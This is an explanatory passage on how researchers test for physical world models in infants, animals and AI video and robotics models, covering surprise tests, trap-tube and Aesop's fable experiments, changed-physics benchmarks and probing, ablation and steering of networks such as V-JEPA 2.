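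The network might also make larger errors on one kind of outcome whether or not it is possible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) guards against this with sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either goes straight on or changes course. Going straight on is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course only when it is blocked. A network that always makes larger errors when the ball changes course will be right about the clear path and wrong about the blocked one, and so score 50%. These sets serve as a control, as did the babies who watched the screen without a box.

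### PLATO and V-JEPA

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used the method on PLATO, a network that learned from computer-generated videos of simple objects and never saw the test events during training. The researchers supplied an outline of each object, matched from frame to frame, so PLATO didn't have to find the objects itself. PLATO encoded each object separately and predicted how it would look next.

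The test covered five expectations, including that objects are solid, move along continuous paths and don't change shape. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing possible ones together so that every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, also occurred in a possible video. A network could therefore detect the violation only by using information from further back than the previous frame. PLATO's errors were reliably larger for the impossible videos in all five categories, even after only 28 hours of training video. Networks that encoded the scene as a whole did much worse. One had more adjustable settings than PLATO but beat chance in only two categories.

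This suggested that a network needs to treat a scene as a set of objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) challenged that conclusion with V-JEPA, a network from Meta that isn't given object outlines. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts blanked out. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor fills in the numbers for the blanks. V-JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. For the surprise test, it predicts the numbers for the coming frames, and the testers measure how far these are from the encoder's numbers for the actual frames.

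V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other collections. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in words. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. But Qwen2-VL and Gemini had to identify the impossible video in words, while the other two models were scored on their prediction errors, so some of the gap may come from the difference in task rather than from what the models learned about physics.

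Untrained networks are an important comparison because they have learned nothing about objects. On GRASP's videos about support, untrained versions of V-JEPA averaged 58%, so those videos must contain some visual clue to the answer. A trained version averaged 98%, which is far too high for the clue to explain. But training did not reliably improve scores on GRASP's tests of solidity, collisions or constant colour, or on InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity.

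Garrido and colleagues suspect that the network failed some of these because it takes in too few frames per second to follow a collision. That would be a failure of performance, like a baby's failure to reach, and the explanation needs the same kind of evidence. One such piece of evidence would be a version of the network that takes in more frames per second and passes.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the original set. The main part has 1,012 videos of realistic scenes with shadows, detailed backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera. Something always hides the crucial object for a while, so the viewer has to remember it. The videos test whether the viewer expects objects to continue to exist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through each other. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

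| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, a video predictor | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.8 |
| People | not tested | 96.4 |

Most of the models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, which favours the models. The people also had a harder task than the video predictors, because they judged each video separately, whereas the testers compared a predictor's errors on two matched videos. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is still probably more than luck. Someone guessing on 506 pairs would do that well only about once in 2,000 attempts, which is too rare for choosing the best of a dozen runs to explain the score. But a network that had learned that solid objects don't pass through each other, and could apply this in realistic scenes,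 would do much better.

Neither the amount of training video nor its source made much difference to scores on IntPhys 2 in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025). A V-JEPA model trained on the kind of video that babies see, 472 hours of recordings from cameras on the heads of three young children, scored 50%. A version trained on 128 hours of online instructional videos scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%.

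Su and colleagues point out that children see far more than 472 hours of the world, and that the recordings leave out what children feel and do. The lack of touch and action seems the more serious limitation, because a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has seen only about 600 hours by two and a half months, when some babies already look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a wall. The comparison is rough, since the babies watched a simple scene on a small stage and IntPhys 2 is much harder to follow.

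More recent evidence gives no sign that V-JEPA 2 does better than its surprise score suggests. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of a large version of V-JEPA 2 while it processed IntPhys 2 videos. The probes told possible from impossible events about 58% of the time and identified which of four visual appearances a clip had about 98% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models, so their scores don't indicate how well current models that answer in words would do.

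### From surprise to a world model

An agent that passes a well-controlled surprise test is sensitive to some regularity that possible events follow and impossible ones break, but this regularity may be simpler than the one the tester had in mind. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore suggested in 1998 that babies in the rotating-screen experiment might remember the box in its place and notice when that place looks different. To do this, a baby must represent what it saw earlier but need not believe that the box still exists behind the screen. Similarly, a network could learn that balls which go behind a screen usually come out on the other side, without representing the ball while it is hidden. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) points out that tests of this kind don't explain how a network organises physical information, so researchers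 must also examine its internal activity.

Some surprise tests require more than noticing an impossible event. Margoni and colleagues describe one in which 11-month-olds watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. They then saw either a larger or a smaller cylinder knock the bug all the way to the end, and they looked longer when the smaller one did it. This event is possible, and it is odd only to someone who has used the medium cylinder to judge how far the small one should send the bug. When the medium cylinder had already sent the bug to the end, infants looked equally long at both. The infants seem to have expected a smaller cylinder to move the bug less far, and to have adjusted that expectation to what they had just seen. That is closer to a model of the dynamics, although a rule such as "smaller things push less" would also explain the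 result.

Surprise also doesn't show that an agent can act on what it has learned. Two-year-olds who open the wrong door are one example, and a network can have large prediction errors without ever choosing an action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) ran a surprise test on a network in three simulated environments, including one with a cube, and the network's error rose when objects were suddenly moved to random places. Testing whether the network could use what it had learned about the cube would require giving it a goal, such as moving the cube to a particular spot.

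Surprise at one violation also doesn't guarantee surprise at a closely related one. In experiments that Margoni and colleagues review, rooks looked longer at pictures of an object that stayed up in mid-air, against the side of a block, or with only a small part of its base resting on the block. Chimpanzees looked longer at the object in mid-air and at the one with too little of its base supported, but not at the one against the side. Chimpanzees seem to expect that an object needs enough contact with something to stay up, but not that the contact has to be underneath.

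## Test with unfamiliar problems and changed equipment

Experimenters found the gap in chimpanzees' expectations about support by putting the block beside the object instead of under it. The same method works on any agent that already does well. The experimenter changes the equipment so that the cue the agent may have learned no longer coincides with what makes the equipment work.

Suppose a child has practised on a see-saw with heavy red blocks and light blue ones, and now always picks the side with the red blocks. The tester can paint every block grey, which changes the appearance but not the physics. A child who judges by weight will carry on as before, while one who judges by colour will have to guess. The tester can also hollow out the red blocks until they are lighter than the blue ones, without changing how they look. A child who judges by weight should then switch to blue, while one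 who judges by colour will wrongly stay with red.

A tester usually learns more from using hollow blocks than from painting the blocks grey, because hollow blocks lead the two children to opposite answers, whereas new paint might just distract a child. But the child needs a way to find out what has changed, such as lifting the blocks first. The first answer after the change matters most, because by the tenth a child could have learned to pick blue without thinking about weight.

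### The trap-tube

In the trap-tube test, food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, next to a hole with a small well beneath it. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it pushes the food across the hole, the food drops into the well and is lost. To get the food, the animal therefore always has to insert the stick at the end further from it.

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this problem to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one learned to solve it. They then turned the tube over, so that the well was on top and could no longer catch anything. The monkey kept putting the stick into the end farther from the food, which suggested that she had learned a rule about distance rather than what the well did.

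Other animals have done somewhat better on trap-tubes. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, list two of five chimpanzees as passing in 140 trials, and three of six New Caledonian crows and seven of eight rooks as passing in 150. The crows and rooks had tubes with two traps, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the monkeys and chimpanzees.

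In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), Daniel Povinelli drew the best-known conclusion from work with the single-trap tube. One of his chimpanzees, Megan, learned to avoid the trap and kept avoiding it when the tube was upside down. From this and many other tool tasks, Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees learn about visible things, such as position and contact, but have no concept of invisible ones, such as gravity or force.

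The inverted tube is weak support for this conclusion because its trap is harmless. An animal that understood the hole perfectly could push from either end, so it would have no reason to give up its habit of avoiding the trap. Jelbert and colleagues point out that adult humans make the same "error". They add that apes did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and that all the subjects in one experiment passed when they didn't need a tool. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably failures of performance.

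A tube with two traps avoids the problem. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, a study of pet dogs, describes a tube with a working trap on one side and, on the other, a trap that looks equivalent but doesn't work. An animal that chooses the wrong side loses its food.

In 2006, Amanda Seed and colleagues tested eight rooks with trap tubes. One harmless trap had a cover, so food rolled over it, and another had no bottom, so food fell through and the rook could get it. After seven rooks had learned to avoid the trap that caught food, Seed and colleagues put both harmless traps into one tube. In one version they closed the ends of the tube, so the food could come out only through the bottomless trap. In another they lowered the tube until the surface below blocked that trap, so the food had to roll over the covered one.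 Both traps had previously led to food, so a learned preference did not help. Only one of the seven rooks solved both versions.

Researchers can also do the opposite and keep the trap but replace the tube. On a trap-table, the animal has to rake food across a flat surface while avoiding a hole. In 2008 Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues found that great apes could solve both the tube and the table, but success with one didn't carry over to the other. Alex Taylor and colleagues reported in 2009 that the three crows that had passed the tube also solved the table. That is better evidence of something general than any result with the inverted tube, although it comes from only three birds.

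### Stones in a tube of water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery tested four rooks on a similar problem, with a worm floating out of reach in a tube. All four dropped in stones until they could get the worm, according to *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm* (Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues, 2018). The rooks had already learned to drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food, so only the water was new.

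An object that sinks raises the water by roughly

rise = volume of the object / area of the water's surface

A rubber block measuring 40 by 10 by 10 millimetres raises the water by about 7 millimetres in a tube 24 millimetres square, but by only about 2 millimetres in one 44 millimetres square. A floating object pushes aside only its own weight of water, so a piece of polystyrene has almost no effect. A tester can use either fact to offer one choice that works and one that doesn't.

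Jelbert and colleagues trained six wild-caught New Caledonian crows to drop stones onto a platform, then tested them. Each crow had 20 trials on each task, though two stopped before the end. In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) tested eight other crows and changed some of the equipment. The table shows how many crows passed and the share of all choices that were correct.

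| Choice | Correct option | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | Water | 5 of 6 (76%) | 3 of 5 (74%) |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | 6 of 6 (88%) | 6 of 6 (85%) |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | 5 of 5 (89%) | 6 of 6 (95%) |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | Narrow | 0 of 5 (39%) | 4 of 6 (64%) |
| Narrow tube with low water or wide tube with high water | Wide | 4 of 4 (87%) | 3 of 4 (79%) |
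| U-tube, connection hidden | Connected tube | 0 of 4 (49%) | 1 of 5 (47%) |
| U-tube, connection visible | Connected tube | not tested | 0 of 5 (44%) |

Four of Jelbert's six crows learned quickly, reliably preferring sinking objects within ten trials. But when the water in the narrow tube was too low to be useful, every crow began by dropping at least three objects into it, and they needed 6 to 11 trials to reliably prefer the wide tube.

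The results for tube width depended on how many objects the crows were given. Jelbert's crows had twelve, enough to get the food from either tube, so a poor choice only meant more work. Logan's crows had four objects, enough only for the narrow tube, and four of the birds came to prefer that tube. Three of these switched to the wide tube when its water was higher. Logan and colleagues point out that these crows may have imagined what would happen in each tube, or may just have noticed that the food moved further in one of them.

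The crows' first choices are more informative, because the birds had not yet seen any results. In Logan's experiment, they got 15 of 17 first choices right when choosing between water and sand, sinking and floating objects, and solid and hollow objects. Someone guessing would do that well about one time in 850. On the tube-width and U-tube tests, they got only five of ten first choices right.

Another of Logan's tests weakens the evidence from the 15 correct choices. Five crows chose solid objects over hollow ones 95% of the time when dropping them onto a platform, even though the objects weighed the same and worked equally well. The crows may have preferred objects that resembled their training stones. All six first choices between solid and hollow objects were correct, and excluding them leaves a score of 9 out of 11, which random guessing would match or beat about 3% of the time. The sinking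 objects may also have looked more like stones than the polystyrene did. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* found that such preferences affect crows' choices but not children's.

### The hidden connection

In the U-tube task, the food floats in a tube too narrow for stones, with a wider tube on each side. A hidden pipe joins one of the wide tubes to the narrow one, so stones dropped into that wide tube raise the food. Coloured marks distinguish the two wide tubes.

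An animal that repeats whatever brings food closer, or that can learn to choose red, should solve this task. But an animal that expects a stone to raise only the water it falls into has no reason to use either wide tube. Jelbert and colleagues therefore suggest that their crows failed because they had some causal understanding, which the hidden pipe contradicted. Eurasian jays had failed in the same way. Children pass reliably only from about age seven or eight, mostly by learning which tube works.

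The argument is clever, but it treats a failure as evidence of understanding, so other explanations need to be ruled out. The wide tubes were only 7 centimetres apart, compared with 30 in the other tasks, and the crows had to watch one tube while dropping stones into another. Logan and colleagues moved the tubes 30 centimetres apart and gave each wide tube its own narrow one. One of the five crows, Kitty, then passed. When the researchers removed the colours and exposed the pipe, all five failed, including Kitty, who had presumably learned the colour. The crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so this result doesn't show how they would have interpreted it.

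### Trial and error

Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reanalysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds, separating each bird's initial preferences from later changes in its choices. In many tasks the birds clearly learned by trial and error, and in a few they preferred one option from the start. Ghirlanda and Lind argue that ordinary learning from rewards can explain both the failures and the successes.

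Hennefield and colleagues analysed each drop separately, because the bird can see after each one whether the food has moved. The 22 birds that chose between water and sand had no reliable preference at first. Their odds of choosing water started at about 0.53 to 1 and grew by 4% with each drop. At that rate, a typical bird would be equally likely to choose either tube after about 16 drops, and would choose water about 86% of the time after 63. When birds chose between solid and hollow objects, the odds favoured solid ones by 57 to 1 from the start, so there was nothing to learn.

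Two further findings count against the birds having a model of displacement. After dropping a stone into water, birds were five times as likely to choose water again as to choose sand, but wasting a stone in sand didn't make them more likely to choose water next. Someone who understood the task would learn from both outcomes. Also, if the birds had worked out that all the tasks depended on raising water, they should have learned later tasks faster than earlier ones, but they didn't. The finding about wasted stones is weaker evidence, because a bird that has settled on water will make long runs of correct choices whatever led it to prefer water.

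Researchers who credit the birds with more can point out that crows and jays learn some rules more easily than others. Jelbert and colleagues cite experiments in which crows that had learned to use large stones and water-filled tubes failed when the same objects merely marked where food was hidden. Jays also didn't learn to prefer a tube of a particular colour. So these birds seem to learn more readily when a cue is physically connected to the result. But an inherited tendency to attend to certain cues could also produce this pattern.

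*Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that children aged four to seven also seem to learn the correct options over five trials, so learning by trial and error separates birds from people less clearly than the reanalyses might suggest. But the children can learn without watching each object bring the reward closer, and no one has shown this for crows.

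The crows learn which objects and tubes work, but there is little sign that they can predict what an untried one would do, as a world model should allow. A fairer test would be a crow's first choice between objects whose appearance is misleading. For example, a crow that had learned with ordinary stones could lift a piece of pumice, which looks like stone but floats, and a heavy object that looks like polystyrene, and then choose one to drop.

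### Video generators with the appearance changed

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional videos of moving, falling and colliding shapes. The models were nearly perfect within the range of their training and failed outside it. Larger models still failed, though all of them were tiny by current standards. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, giving colour priority over shape, so a ball in the colour of the training squares could turn into a square.

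Saman Motamed and colleagues tested full-scale video generators in 2025 with Physics-IQ, a set of 396 videos of real experiments. A model is given the beginning of a video and generates the rest. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as closely as two recordings of the same experiment match each other. None of the original models reached 30. Sora's videos looked the most realistic but had the lowest score.

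Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, object that Physics-IQ measures similarity to a recording and doesn't test physical laws directly. They instead measure quantities in the generated video. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should reach a peak height one quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed or the strength of gravity. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 tasks. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), the models averaged 98.75 on free fall for showing a complete and continuous event but 13.88 for physics. In the examples the report describes, the balls fell at a nearly constant speed instead of accelerating.

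These tests compare videos with reality but don't systematically vary one thing at a time. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) does this by keeping the type of event the same (a fall, a collision or an object passing behind another) and changing the camera angle, the scene, the object or its colour. The best open model tested, MiniMax-H3, succeeded on 36% of videos. A video also fails if its background shifts, so the score doesn't measure physics alone.

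The models performed best with changes of colour. Moving the camera substantially affected the quality of every model's videos, although the event stayed the same. Begiristain and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' predictions depend on the view rather than on objects in space. It could also mean that some views are harder to draw.

### Video generators with the physics changed

The reverse test is to change gravity and leave everything else alone. A ball released at the same velocity should then follow a different path while the camera and background stay fixed (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026). The most thorough version is *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a sliding book that hits a can. The researchers gave ten models a starting picture and a description that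 included values such as the strength of gravity. They then estimated the gravity in each generated video by simulating the scene with many values and choosing the one that best matched the motion. On correct videos, this method is off by 3.6%.

Within a scene, the gravity in the models' videos barely correlated with the gravity in the description. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest errors, but in one of its videos that should have had the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, objects moved as if it were 11.8. An object would fall 1 metre in 0.41 seconds at that value, instead of 1.11.

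Li and colleagues also tested models on pairs of cases on either side of a tipping point. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. When the description mentioned the expected outcome, the best model got both cases in a pair right 42% of the time. When it didn't, no model exceeded 12%. MiniMax-H3 was right in 67% of single cases near a tipping point but in only 23% of pairs, so a model can do fairly well on single cases without responding to the difference that changes the outcome.

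The free-fall results, which don't depend on an unusual value for gravity, suggest that the models' difficulty isn't only with connecting a number in a sentence to a movement. Still, the tests don't rule out that the models have learned how things fall and fail only at making that connection.

Doing fairly well on unfamiliar problems isn't proof of a world model either. In *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared two networks on puzzles in which placing a ball correctly sets off a chain of events. One predicted how the objects would move, and the other judged the starting picture directly. On types of puzzle absent from training, the network that predicted no motion scored 56, against 51 for the other. A network given the true motion from a simulator scored about 95, so accurate predictions would help a great deal.

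### A robot that succeeds 61 times in 100

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and tested them on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This is an achievement for a model that isn't specifically a robot controller, and it supports the claim that the model can control a simulated humanoid across these tasks.

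The success rate alone is little evidence of how the model succeeded. An average of 61% could mean that the model nearly always managed six tasks and almost never the other four, or that it managed each a little more than half the time. A controller that notices an object slipping and tightens its grip can also succeed without having predicted the slip. If separate software keeps a robot balanced, the language model isn't responsible for that part of the success.

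A result can have the correct outcome but the wrong dynamics. In PhysResponse, Li and colleagues checked 2,385 results for both outcome and gravity. Of these, 929 had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity, while only 48 had nearly the right gravity and the wrong outcome. Many tasks can likewise be completed despite errors. If a box has to end up somewhere on a table, for example, a push of almost any strength can get it there.

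Changing the physics would make the result more informative. Suppose the robot has to slide a box to a mark and then let it stop by itself. The box travels

distance = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed when the robot lets go and μ is the friction between box and table. With μ at 0.3, a box released at 1 metre per second slides 17 centimetres. If the tester swaps in a table that looks the same but has half the friction, the box will slide 34 centimetres, and the correct speed for the old mark drops to 0.71 metres per second. The tester could let the robot slide a different object across the new table once and then look at its first push of the box. A robot that slows down by about the right amount has used what it learned about friction to work out a new case. One that needs ten attempts may only have corrected its errors.

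### Knowing what is unfamiliar

These tests assume that the tester knows what the agent has encountered before. This is hard to establish even for crows. Wild New Caledonian crows drop nuts onto hard surfaces to crack them, and nobody has a record of everything a captured bird has seen. It is far harder for a model trained on much of the internet, because the training data may include thousands of videos or written solutions very similar to the test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that accuracy cannot in principle distinguish understanding physics from earlier exposure to similar problems.

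Training a model from scratch, as Kang and colleagues did, lets a tester know what the model has seen, but the results may not apply to larger models. Testers can also withhold some cases during training. Li and colleagues withheld four of the 20 interactions when they gave one video generator further training, but they acknowledge that those four contained no new objects and no new ranges of gravity, friction or speed, so the cases were unfamiliar in only one respect. A tester should therefore say whether a case has a new combination of familiar parts, a quantity of a new size or a new law.

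A tester could also invent a physical law, such as that balls fall a distance proportional to the cube of the time, and show the agent a few examples. The agent is unlikely to have practised with that law. But if it fails, it may still have a good model of real physics, like Wu's map user that couldn't draw a new map.

### Failures that people share

People also fail many tests of this kind. Adults avoid a trap even when it can't catch anything, and astronauts who knew they were in orbit still moved as if balls would accelerate downwards. A video generator makes a similar mistake when it gives the Moon roughly the Earth's gravity, although the astronauts partly adapted.

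The best-known evidence comes from outside physics. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thought of this. About three in ten did after reading a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. When the experimenters added that the story might help, about three-quarters solved the problem.

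Most of these people had the knowledge they needed but didn't see that it applied. If an agent fails a distant problem, a tester should therefore try a hint that points to the relevant experience without giving the answer, and should give people the same problem. If most people fail it too, the agent's failure is weak evidence against a world model. Failure at a very near problem is much stronger evidence, as when a child who has just lifted the hollow red blocks still expects them to go down.

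## Look inside the agent

When an agent fails to solve a problem, its answers rarely show whether it lacked the knowledge or just didn't use it. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also record and change any of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Neuroscientists can record and change activity in only a small part of an animal's brain at a time.

### Reading a quantity off the activity

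Suppose researchers want to know whether a network carries information about the speed of a rolling ball. They can use a probe as follows:

1. Show the network several hundred videos of balls rolling at known speeds, and record its activity at one layer, which is one stage of its processing. The activity for each video might be a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. Set some of the videos aside.
3. Train the probe on the rest to turn the 1,024 numbers into a speed. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The network itself stays as it was.
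4. Test the probe on the videos set aside, then repeat the procedure for other layers.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in speed that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average speed scores 0. The test videos are essential because a probe with 1,024 weights can fit 300 training videos perfectly even if their speed labels are random.

A good score on new videos may come more from the probe than from the network, because a powerful probe can work out the speed itself. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) seem to have met this problem in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and ran a surprise test on each predictor. Even the predictor trained on the earliest layer did well, though simpler probes could hardly tell possible events from impossible ones at that layer. They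 think the predictor had itself learned what the layer lacked.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of similar videos, one plausible and one not, and counted a pair only if the probe got both right. Their best probe of V-JEPA scored 95%. As controls, they shuffled the frames of each video, which lowered the score to 72%, and repeated a single frame, which lowered it to 11%. So the probe relied on change over time and not just on how the scene looked. They also retrained the probe with random labels, and its score fell to 10%. This makes a flaw in the test unlikely, but it doesn't show how much of the original score came from the probe rather than from V-JEPA, since no probe can learn anything useful from random labels.

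A better control is to train an equally powerful probe on something else, such as the network's input or output. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, did this with diffusion models that generate human movements from a text description. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, producing an estimate of the finished movement at each step. One fifth of the way through, a linear probe of one layer predicted the final figure's balance with an R² of 0.85. Calculating the balance directly from the estimate gave only 0.78, as if the network had information that wasn't yet in its estimate.

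But a carefully trained probe of the estimate scored 0.89, and adding the layer's activity didn't improve on that. To check that this comparison could detect hidden information, Ghorbani added a faint artificial signal to the activity, and the comparison detected it. The activity did improve predictions of how fast jumping figures would fall, raising R² from 0.35 to 0.43, but this advantage had almost disappeared by 60% of the way through.

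The number of training examples also matters. When Ghorbani trained probes on only 25 text descriptions, calculating balance directly outperformed all of them, but with about 200 descriptions the probes did better. A study with little data can thus reach the opposite conclusion from a larger one about the same network.

### Disabling parts and changing quantities

Even a well-controlled reading doesn't show that the network uses the information. One way to test this is ablation, disabling part of the network and seeing what it does worse. If the network gets worse at predicting where a ball will go but still recognises objects as well as before, the disabled part probably matters for prediction. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may carry the same information.

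Steering means changing a network's internal activity and watching the output. For example, researchers shift the activity in the direction that a probe associates with higher speed, then check whether the ball in the network's prediction rolls faster. Success is stronger evidence than an ablation result because steering has to produce a particular change, whereas almost any damage can make a network worse.

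*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes a steering experiment on video generators. The researchers repeated runs in which a ball had rolled left, using the same starting noise, but pushed the generator's internal activity in the direction their probe associated with rolling right. If the ball now rolled right, the push was the reason. As a control, they pushed the activity the opposite way, which should not have reversed any balls. In every generator, the rightward push reversed far more balls than the control did, and more than asking for a rightward roll in the text prompt did.

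So these generators use their information about which way the ball is rolling. But the ball's direction is part of its state, and the experiment doesn't show whether the generators represent how the ball would respond to a slope or a collision.

Where researchers measure the effect of an intervention also matters. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports steering the network VideoMAE's internal representation of how physically plausible a video is. But the researchers measured the change inside the network and had not yet turned the altered activity into video. Their result shows that they can control the representation, but not that the network's output depends on it.

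### Where physics becomes readable in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues examined three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAEv2, the kind of network that predicts missing pixels.

Researchers trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys, the benchmark on which V-JEPA had done well in surprise tests. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, the probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About one third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to about 85–95%. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated the network. The large VideoMAEv2 had a similar jump, but smaller versions didn't reliably show one.

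The jump depends on the task, and it seems to involve following events over time. Joseph and colleagues also found a jump when they trained probes to detect shuffled frames, but not when they trained probes to count objects, recognise pictures or classify short videos of actions.

To test which quantities could be read from the network's layers, the researchers made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, possibly because each piece of video that enters the network covers two frames and so already contains the amount of change between them. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. At that depth, a probe trained to read direction from one half of the picture also began to work on the other half. In earlier layers, the information about direction was tied to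 particular places in the picture.

Probes could read acceleration as early as speed, which Joseph and colleagues take as a sign that the network doesn't calculate acceleration from velocity, as a physics engine would. Their data can't show this, because every ball in their acceleration videos started from rest and accelerated steadily for two thirds of a second. Its average speed in metres per second was therefore always one third of its acceleration in metres per second squared, and a probe could have read the average speed instead.

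They also compared the activity that encoded direction with the activity that encoded the difference between possible and impossible. If a layer's 1,024 numbers are treated as coordinates in a 1,024-dimensional space, each code occupies some of those dimensions. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the code for direction took up 136 dimensions and contained about 13% of the code for possibility. A random set of 136 dimensions would contain about the same share (136/1024), so the two codes overlapped no more than expected by chance.

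For the ablation, Joseph and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism by which each piece of the video takes in information from other pieces. In the layers around the jump, some attention is unusually local, linking pieces that are close together in space and time. They blocked these links and measured what probes could still read:

| Blocked links | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (% correct) | Recognising pictures (% correct) |
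|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches apart in the picture | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 time steps apart | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The ablation hardly changed picture recognition, so it did not simply break the network. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two physical readings depend on the same local processing but not on a shared code. The table supports the claim that the codes are separate. Blocking links across time reduced judgements of possibility to chance, while direction stayed fairly readable. Blocking both kinds of link made direction nearly unreadable, while judgements of possibility stayed above chance.

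Finally, they steered direction. Changing it along the dimensions found by a single probe had little effect. They had to use the dimensions found by about 20 probes before a separate probe, trained on other videos, gave a reading close to the direction they wanted. That probe's average error fell from 83 degrees to 12.

The researchers measured the results of both the ablation and the steering with another probe. They learned where the information comes from and how to alter it, but not whether V-JEPA 2 relies on it to predict the next part of a video.

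### Does understanding need compact variables?

A physics engine stores a ball's velocity as two or three numbers and uses them for every question about the ball. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks they studied contain no such compact, shared variables. They think this favours theories in which people judge physical events by separate rules for separate tasks, rather than by running something like a physics engine.

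Compactness seems a poor requirement for understanding. As Joseph and colleagues point out, primate brains also spread the direction of motion over many cells, each of which responds most to its own preferred direction. In V-JEPA 2, the units that respond to direction form the same kind of ring. If a spread-out code ruled out understanding, people would probably not understand motion either. It also doesn't matter that the network separates speed from direction, while a physics engine would normally store horizontal and vertical velocity, because each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other.

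Sharing a representation across tasks matters more, because by Yetman's standard a representation should serve more than one. Here the tasks are predicting where the ball will go and noticing when it has gone somewhere impossible. An agent with a separate representation for each task would have to learn the same fact twice, and could correct one copy without the other.

But the lack of overlap between the two codes is weaker evidence against sharing than it appears, because the codes could be separate even if the network works out one from the other. A ball can vanish whichever way it is rolling. If a physics engine used direction to predict each frame and compared the frame with its prediction, it would give a large error when the ball vanished, but that error would be unrelated to direction. The ablation is better evidence, because the network kept some ability to detect impossible events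 when direction was barely readable. A more direct test would be to change the direction code partway through a video of a possible event and see whether the network's activity then signals an impossible one.

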